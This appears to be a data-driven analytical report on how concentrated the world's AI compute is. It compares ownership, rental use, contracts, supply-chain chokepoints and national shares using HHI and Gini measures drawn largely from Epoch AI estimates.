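The dataset also omits the chips that Microsoft and Meta design themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of these, though Epoch AI notes that both companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Including them would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly. Chips from smaller designers such as Cerebras are missing too, and including those would lower the hyperscalers' share.

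Weak early data are a problem for the trend but not for the latest figure. Chips sold before 2024 make up only about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025, but about 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's coverage of TPUs begins only in late 2022, so Google's older chips are missing from the starting point, which may make the 63% too low and the later rise too steep. But the effect is probably modest. A TPU v4 counts as only 0.14 H100-equivalents, so it would take about 720,000 missing ones to raise the starting share by 1.4 percentage points. Older Nvidia chips, which had many owners, are also missing.

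Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese computing capacity. Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already includes them. Epoch AI assumes that they came through server makers and small cloud companies, not hyperscalers. If so, counting them under China instead of "everyone else" raises China's share without changing the 71%.

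The figures also include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips either, though there are probably few of them because the stock is so young.

Epoch AI wants to know who controls the chips, so it doesn't apply a strict legal test of ownership. For example, it attributes the chips in xAI's Colossus 2 data centre to xAI, although outside investors own part of the data centre. Oracle is reportedly buying the chips for a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, while other companies own the site. Epoch AI advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets.

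### Between seven and eight equal owners

On these figures, the HHI for chip owners is at least 1,265, the sum of the squared shares of the seven named companies. The remaining 22% of capacity belongs to Chinese companies and "everyone else", and would add almost nothing to the HHI if thousands of small owners held it.

The upper limit depends on how large an unnamed owner could be. If one company held the whole 22%, it would add more than 470 points, but it would also be the second-largest owner in the world and very hard to miss. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. If no unnamed company is larger than CoreWeave, the remainder adds at most 91 points, with five companies at 4.25% each and a sixth at 0.5%.

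The HHI is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,355, and the effective number of owners is between 7.4 and 7.9. Reporting Chinese companies as one group makes little difference, because even if one company owned all their officially purchased chips, it would add fewer than 30 points to the HHI.

This HHI is well below the merger threshold of 1,800 and suggests much less concentration than "five companies own 71%", but the two figures are consistent. A top-five share of 71% could give an HHI of about 1,000 if the five companies had equal shares and all the others were tiny, or about 5,000 if one company had nearly all of the 71%. The actual distribution is close to the first case. Google has a quarter of the chips, three rivals have between 11% and 18% each, and Oracle's small share adds little to the index.

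The calculation still has to include the remainder. If an analyst left it out because the data were messy and compared only the five hyperscalers, the HHI would rise above the merger threshold, to about 2,440, even though the companies were the same. The effective number would be 4.1.

Uncertainty about Google matters more than uncertainty about the unnamed owners. At the low end of the range for TPUs, Google has about 21% of the world's capacity and the lower limit for the HHI falls to about 1,160. At the high end, Google has about 27% and the limit rises to about 1,330. The headline top-five share is less sensitive to this error, ranging only from 70% to 72%, because extra TPUs increase both Google's holdings and the world total.

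The five companies' exact share is still uncertain. When Epoch AI first announced the result in April 2026, it estimated their share at about two-thirds of the total, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The later figures are three or four percentage points higher at both dates but show about the same rise, so the increase seems better established than the exact share.

### Speed, power or money

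Google's lead depends on measuring chips by their peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion. Microsoft accounted for about 21% of that, or around $42 billion. Google accounted for about 9% and spent another $12–13 billion on TPUs, for a total of around $30 billion. Microsoft therefore spent more on these chips, even though Google ended the year with over 40% more computing capacity. Rounding doesn't affect this result, because Microsoft would have spent more at any Nvidia revenue above about $104 billion.

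This is largely because Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which helps design and supply it. That price leaves out Google's own design costs, whereas Nvidia's prices cover its design costs and its profit. A ranking by money therefore depends partly on how many chips each company has and partly on whether it has to buy them from Nvidia.

Measuring chips by electric power gives another answer. The table uses Epoch AI's chip data to show how much power and money it takes to match the speed of one H100.

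| Chip | Speed of one chip (H100 = 1) | Watts per H100-equivalent | Dollars per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 1,130 | $13,600 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 410 | $4,400 |

Measuring by power instead of speed would make an owner of TPU v5e chips look larger and an owner of the newer v6e look smaller. It can also change a ranking. In the first quarter of 2023, Google's TPU deliveries came to about 25,000 H100-equivalents, well below the 57,000 for Nvidia's H100. But the TPUs ranked higher by power, at about 51 megawatts compared with 40 for the H100s, because most of them were the slower v4.

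These are the power ratings of the chips alone. A data centre uses roughly twice as much, including cooling and other equipment. Power is the natural unit for measuring who is using the electricity grid, but it is poor for comparing computing capacity across chip generations because it overstates the capacity of inefficient chips.

Counting chips would be even worse, because an old chip would count as much as a new one. Nvidia accounts for about half of the chips sold but 66% of the computing capacity.

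Peak speed works best as a measure for training, where calculation is usually the bottleneck. When a chip runs a finished model, it often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer chips probably score better on the index than their speed alone would suggest, which would favour the owners who bought most recently. Epoch AI's ownership shares still use 8-bit speed, so it isn't clear how much the index would change the ranking of owners.

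### A larger share of a much larger stock

The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points while the stock of chips grew about eightfold, because they bought new chips faster than everyone else. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to a world total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers went from about 1.6 million to 14.2 million, a ninefold increase. Everyone else's holdings also grew, from about 0.9 million to 5.8 million, more than a sixfold increase.

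Chinese companies are the clearest case of a falling share and a growing stock. The chips that Epoch AI's data suggest they had bought officially by early 2024 amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 10% of the total. By the end of 2025 they had just over a million, or 5%. Their share halved while their computing capacity roughly quadrupled. (The early figure omits Huawei chips sold before 2024, so the real growth was somewhat slower.)

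The five hyperscalers got about 72% of the 17.5 million H100-equivalents added between the two dates. If they kept getting 72% of new chips, their overall share would level off at 72%. To reach 80%, they would have to get more than 80% of new chips for a time. Nvidia's latest disclosure is slight evidence against such a rise, since other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

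Shares of the world's AI computing capacity can change quickly because so much of it is new. The total tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. If Google had bought no chips in a year when the total tripled, its share would have fallen from 25% to about 8%, even if it kept all its existing chips. A company therefore has to keep buying chips to maintain its share while the total is growing.

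The computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 became widely available. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

Sales in 2026 were already large enough to change estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, around half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of the year's TPUs were due to go to Anthropic, which had ordered $21 billion worth to own rather than rent. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Oracle owned at the end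 of 2025. Once those chips arrive, Epoch AI can no longer assign every TPU to Google.

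## Does the answer change if use or control is counted instead of ownership?

Different companies come out on top if chips are counted by who uses them instead of who owns them. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of Google's chips. OpenAI owned almost no chips but probably used more than any other developer.

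### One data centre, five measures

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, or 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). xAI owns these chips and used them for its own models until May 2026, when its parent company, SpaceX, rented the whole site and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. The deal changed who uses the chips but not who owns them.

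| Measure of holdings | Who holds Colossus 1 after the deal | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | SpaceX | Who keeps the chips when the contract ends? |
| Chips rented | Anthropic | Who can train and run models on them now? |
| Chips operated | SpaceX | Who runs the site day to day? |
| Chips contracted for the future | Anthropic, until either side gives notice | Who expects to use them later? |
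| Chips a party could cut off | SpaceX, on 90 days' notice | Whose refusal would hurt? |

Colossus 1 was only about 1.4% of the world total, so the choice of measure hardly affects global figures. It matters a lot for the two developers, because a table of chip owners doesn't show the change. The site provided over 40% of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025 and was equivalent to almost a quarter of what Anthropic was using.

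A company can also rent out some chips while renting others. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and it has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

Contract length also affects the answer. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Elon Musk described the Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. Anthropic's stock-market filing in October showed longer terms. By then there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the earliest dates for giving notice were in January and March 2027. The filing put the deal's maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Ninety days at the full rate would cost only about $9 billion. Anthropic therefore holds several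 years of compute if we count what the contract allows, but only a few months' worth if we count what it guarantees.

### From gigawatts to chips

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. He suggests that smaller developers, open-weight models and systems for tasks such as recommending videos used much of the rest.

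OpenAI hasn't said how many chips it rents, but it has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI works out how much each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and networking equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so the same power could run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s.

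The answer therefore depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips and that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling around then. This gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The main doubt is what OpenAI's gigawatts cover. Epoch AI thinks they most likely cover only computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other building systems. In that case, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100-equivalents. At typical rental prices, the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 would rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, so the higher figure, which assumes computing equipment only, looks right.

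Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic is less certain because it depends on a rival's estimate. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. The total is plausible because one Amazon campus in Indiana, built largely for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

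Converting these numbers to shares requires a world total, which depends on how long chips take to be switched on after they are sold. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 9% of the 20 million, 11% of the 16 million and 14.5% of the 12 million. Most of the range from 10% to 15% therefore comes from uncertainty about how many chips are running worldwide, rather than uncertainty about OpenAI's 1.74 million.

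There is little evidence on the delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut that time to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, well before they reach a data centre.

Epoch AI published fuller estimates in September 2026, including the following medians for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share if 16 million were operating |
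|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |
| All five | 6.15 | | 38% |

If only 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, the five developers would still have slightly under half, with about 5.7 million, or 47%. This total assumes a six-month delay between the sale of Google's and Meta's chips and their use. The original estimates for these two companies assume a delay of only about three months, so they count more chips as running. Using them unadjusted would make the five developers' share appear to be 51%.

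The developers' share was also rising. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 put the five developers' total at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of all chips sold by then. A year later their share was 31%.

### Borrowed models and advertising chips

Some chips are hard to assign to either the AI developer or the cloud company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own hardware and sells access to them, and Amazon does the same with Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock create the demand that keeps those chips busy, which is a reason to count the chips as Anthropic's. But a developer may be unable to switch such chips to its own research, because the cloud company operates them.

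Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting when deciding which chips to count. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude on other companies' clouds and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used, and before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out.

This makes the two developers look closer than they would under a single rule. OpenAI's estimated compute is 1.46 times Anthropic's. Microsoft's chips might add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, which would raise the ratio to as much as about 1.8. Anthropic's total already includes the equivalent chips, which make up roughly 10% of it, and excluding them for both developers would give a ratio of about 1.6. Including such chips makes sense for measuring how much of the world's compute runs a developer's models, but less sense for measuring how much compute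 the developer could use to train its next model.

Google's chips raise a different problem. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes both customers who rent chips and businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. The other half serves Google itself, including DeepMind's research, the consumer version of Gemini and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

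DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, which puts DeepMind's share at roughly 1.6 million. Google disclosed the half-and-half split, but the other two percentages are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could be between a third and two-thirds.

Meta doesn't even disclose how it splits its AI chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. Its recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, need a lot of these chips. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not generative AI. It then spent heavily to recruit AI researchers and promised them more compute. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at about half, with a range of 33% to 80%.

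A measure of the compute currently used for frontier AI should leave out chips that are choosing advertisements, because they contribute nothing to frontier models. But Meta can reassign its advertising chips without buying anything or asking anyone's permission, as its shift towards frontier AI in 2025 suggests, so a measure of what companies could do at short notice should include at least some of them. Reassigning them would cost Meta money, because recommendations bring in much of its revenue.

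Companies that rent chips also choose how to use them. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Amazon and Google owned many of the chips, but Anthropic decided how to divide their use between serving customers and developing its next models.

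### More users than owners, but only two big renters

The five developers' shares give an HHI for chip use of at least 330. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says these five developers probably had the most compute, which supports assuming that no other user was larger than OpenAI. Under that assumption, the HHI is at most about 970, and the effective number of users is between 10 and 30. Treating Google and Meta as one user each, with their advertising included, raises the upper limit on the HHI to about 1,070.

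All of these figures are below 1,265, the minimum for ownership, which is equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners. So chip use was less concentrated than chip ownership at the end of 2025, because the largest owners rented chips to many customers.

Contracts for future compute look very different. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $1.57 trillion of signed contracts, of which OpenAI accounts for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion. Microsoft is third, with $71 billion. These figures give an HHI of about 4,030, the same concentration as a market with 2.5 buyers of equal size.

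That comparison exaggerates the two developers' future share of compute, because a list of contracts leaves out chips that companies acquire for their own use, such as those in a data centre Google builds for DeepMind or those Meta buys for itself. The HHI of 4,030 describes the rental market, where OpenAI and Anthropic are by far the largest customers.

The contracts also differ in how binding they are. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable, including minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips. OpenAI has no public filing, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. Anthropic expected only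 $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027. A large contract may therefore be for data centres that haven't been built yet.

### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Josh You's May article gives a simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose the two developers start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute every year, while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

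Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which he rounds to about 80%.

This requires the two developers to take a growing share of new chips. In the first year, total compute grows from 1 to 3 units and theirs from 0.2 to 0.8, so they take 0.6 of the 2 units added, or 30%. Their share of new chips then rises by a third each year. The table starts the illustration at the end of 2025.

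| Year | Share of new chips the two developers need | Their share of all chips at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 27% |
| 2027 | 40% | 36% |
| 2028 | 53% | 47% |
| 2029 | 71% | 63% |
| 2030 | 95% | 84% |

If the trend continued, the two developers would need 126% of new chips in 2031, so by then either they must slow down or the industry must speed up. Keeping up fourfold growth at that point would mean more than doubling the world's spending on chips and data centres every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which You considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

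Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two developers to get there sooner. The title of his August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, is stronger than his forecast, which was that they would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if the trend continued. He counted chips they rent, including Amazon's Bedrock chips when those chips run Claude.

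Patel estimates that the two developers are getting about 30% of the compute added in 2026, the same as in You's illustration, and will get 40–50% in 2027. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the two developers get 30% in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they will have gained about 32 gigawatts by the end of 2027. To have half of everything added over the three years, they would need about 62% of the 2028 additions, which would be a big but not absurd jump from 45% the year before.

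The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested a more extreme outcome in which the two developers had a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. On Dylan Patel's figures, they would need over 90% of the compute added that year. Published plans are much smaller. Anthropic's capacity is due to reach 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and just over 15 in 2028, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Plans can grow, but it would be surprising if both companies more than tripled their plans within two years.

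Patel himself sees price as the main obstacle. Compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and at that price almost anyone can make money by downloading an open-weight model and selling access to it. To take 70% of the world's compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid all these sellers, perhaps by paying $25–50 million per megawatt a year. They could afford this only if their models kept earning far more per chip than everyone else's. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to rent out so much of their capacity.

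Caution about safety could slow them down too. Patel pointed out that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and was holding back its Astra model, and that Anthropic also had an unreleased model. If developers withhold their best models, rivals catch up with the models on sale, and the developers have less money to bid for chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month, so that delay was short, but longer ones would weaken his forecast.

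Financing seems unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, as Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's example in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*

Spending in late 2026 broadly fits the trend. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But its spending probably overstates its recent gains in computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $5 billion of that quarter's spending went on short-term compute, which costs more than Anthropic's long-term contracts.

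AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection that is part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, has held up fairly well so far. It expected the largest two or three developers to have shares of 15–20% each by the end of 2027. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 36% at that point, or 18% each if their shares are equal.

### Concentration further up the supply chain

Everyone who owns or rents AI chips depends on the much smaller number of companies that make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected an HHI for each stage of the supply chain, using data up to July 2026. The table adds the effective number for each stage.

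| Stage | Holders compared | Leading share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Companies | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
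| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips.

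Akimitsu squares the share of each named holder but not the combined share of the small ones, so the results are minimums. For packaging, a 90% share gives 8,100 points (90²), and the uncounted 10% could add at most 100. He measures shares against the published market total, even when his sources name only some of the producers. If the named producers add up to more than that total, he uses their sum instead, so that no share can exceed 100%. He labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy, depending on how directly the data show it.

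The two lowest figures are proxies. The figure for models comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models and whose customers may not be typical. The figure for cloud computing covers revenue from all cloud services, not just AI. Still, the HHI for chip ownership, calculated from different data, falls between the two.

The table also compares companies in some rows and countries in others. China's 99% share of gallium may be split among several competing companies, in which case an HHI for companies would be lower. The mineral figures therefore can't be ranked against the others. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because the HHI rises from about 1,150 to the maximum of 10,000 across the stages that compare companies.

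Nvidia's share isn't in the table because Akimitsu had no full breakdown for AI chips, only an estimate that one company supplies 86% of them. Epoch AI attributes 66% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia chips. The figures probably differ because Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which aren't sold on the open market. Squaring these shares gives a minimum HHI of about 7,400 for sales and 4,400 for capacity, so even here the result depends on which we count.

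### Does a supplier that can stop production hold compute?

A monopolist usually profits by raising its price, but that is a weak threat for many of these materials. Akimitsu explains this with the share of a product's cost that goes on each input:

Percentage rise in the product's cost ≈ input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

The danger with gallium is losing the supply altogether. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium would make the chip only 0.1% more expensive. But if the chip needs gallium and there is none, nobody can make the chip.

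China has already tried something like this. It required export licences for gallium from 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply, but the world's stock of AI chips still tripled in 2025. The ban didn't test a complete cut-off, because it applied to the United States, whereas Taiwan makes about 92% of leading-edge chips. Still, the episode shows that a near-total share of production doesn't automatically give a country the power to halt the industry.

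The time needed to find another source matters as much as the supplier's share. The markets for gallium and for ASML's machines both have an HHI close to 10,000, but a refusal by ASML to sell would be much harder to work around because its machines have no substitute. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and existing ore-processing plants outside China could recover much more of it if they installed the equipment.

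If Nvidia or TSMC stopped supplying a company, the chips already in its data centres would keep running, and its share of the world total would fall only as others expanded. It would lose two-thirds of its share in a year of growth like 2025's, but only a sixth if the world total grew by 20%. A chip maker's threat to stop supply is therefore strongest when the industry is growing fast. A landlord can also take away chips that a company already uses. SpaceX, which rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, could take it back after the notice period, however fast the industry was growing.

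Suppliers' shares overlap, so they can't go into the same calculation as owners' or renters' shares. ASML could withhold the machines needed for practically all leading-edge chips, and TSMC could refuse to package about 90% of AI chips. Their shares would total about 190%, but the shares in an HHI must add up to 100%.

A more basic objection to saying that these companies hold compute is that they don't control how chips are used. ASML can block future chip production but can't decide which models anyone trains, whereas Anthropic, which can't make chips, can change what more than a million of them do at short notice. Counting ASML as the holder of all the world's compute would hide this difference, but everyone else still depends on ASML, and a measure that left it out would not show how much.

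Listing vetoes separately is clearer, with how much supply each party could stop, how soon the stoppage would take effect, and how long others would take to replace the lost supply. Governments belong on the same list. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, but smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing capacity, so the United States has a much weaker veto over what Chinese companies end up using than over official sales.

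## Does it matter whether companies, countries or people are compared?

AI compute can look fairly evenly shared or extremely unequal, depending on whether companies or people are compared. Compute use among the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 had a Gini coefficient of only 0.18. But if we split the world's AI compute by country and divide each country's share evenly among its people, the Gini coefficient across all people is about 0.81 on the usual figures for 2025.

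| Reference group | What the comparison helps to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | How close is the race to train the best models? | As concentrated as 4.5 equal developers |
| All chip owners | How many companies decide who can buy or rent compute? | As concentrated as 7.4–7.9 equal owners |
| All countries | Which governments have AI compute on their soil? | As concentrated as 1.7–1.9 equal countries |
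| All people | How far is compute from an equal split per person? | Gini of at least 0.7–0.8 |
| Shareholders | Who gets the profits, and who chooses the directors? | Depends on whether we count shares or votes |

A developer that wants to convince regulators it has strong rivals has good reason to compare itself only with other frontier developers. OpenAI, the largest of the five frontier developers, used less than three times as much compute as xAI, the smallest. People who fear that developers are racing each other might choose the same group, because it shows how close the race is. But the comparison starts with a fixed list of five companies, so it can't show how hard it would be for a sixth to join them.

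Chip owners are a better group for a start-up looking for compute to rent, or for a competition authority worried about the cloud companies.

Governments have an interest in comparing countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting AI data centres will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it, and they want democracies to host more of these centres. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. Both treat the United States as a single holder, although American companies compete fiercely with each other and the government owns few of their chips.

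Anyone who cares about global inequality has reason to compare people, since a country of a million shouldn't count as much as a country of a billion. A company accused of hoarding compute might also prefer to focus on people, by pointing to shareholders who include millions of ordinary savers with pension and index funds.

### Where the cloud companies keep their AI chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, produced the best-known map of AI compute. Their paper, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), covers how much AI compute is on each country's territory, and the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and of those that supply the chips.

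Researchers examined the customer websites of nine cloud providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They listed each provider's cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, and noted which offered AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered them, in 33 countries. (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries.) Twenty-four of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only country in South America where these providers offered AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

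The 132 AI hubs look very different when sorted by location and by the provider's nationality.

| | Hubs located there | Hubs run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (location) or Europe (companies) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| Elsewhere | 57 (43%) | 0 |

When hubs are grouped by the provider's nationality, the HHI is about 5,200, close to that of a market with two equal companies. When they are grouped by the country where they are located, it is only about 800 to 1,320, assuming that no other country has more hubs than China. American companies run 87 hubs, but the United States has only 26, so at least 61 of the companies' hubs must be abroad. That is more than half of the 106 hubs outside the United States.

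These counts give a hub with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with a hundred thousand, so the United States' 20% share of hubs is not an estimate of its share of compute. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same method, acknowledges that the method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many.

The nine providers in the census account for about 70% of the public cloud market. The census leaves out smaller local providers, government supercomputers and private clusters such as xAI's Colossus. The lack of private clusters is a serious gap for anyone interested in frontier AI. The researchers chose three providers from each region, so they included the three European ones because of interest in European policy, not because of their size.

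A 2023 pilot covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. By the OECD's count, 13 of its 38 member countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, four had compute suitable only for running them, and the other 21 had neither. The later census found 225 regions but added three providers, so the increase isn't a growth rate.

### How much compute each country has

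Estimates of how much AI computing power each country has have usually come from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips wired together to work on the same task. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the database and China had 15%. Countries that used to matter in supercomputing, such as Germany, Japan and France, had very little of it.

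People often quote these figures as shares of the world's AI compute, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind them, estimates that its database covered only 10–20% of the total. If coverage was 20%, the known American clusters made up 15% of the world total. The other 80% could have been in any country, so the American share could in principle have been anywhere from 15% to 95%.

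The errors are probably also systematic. US companies tend to announce their largest data centres, whereas Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose theirs. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because of limited coverage and the general secrecy around China's computing infrastructure.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates based on a different method. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds the chips that China makes for itself and estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American figure is close to the one from the cluster database. Because the two methods have almost nothing in common, this agreement is a good reason to believe both figures.

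China's figure of 10% is lower than the earlier 15%, but the cluster database is a small sample, and a few large Chinese systems could easily account for the difference. China's share therefore didn't necessarily fall by a third. The 10% fits Epoch AI's smuggling research, which implies that Chinese companies had about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

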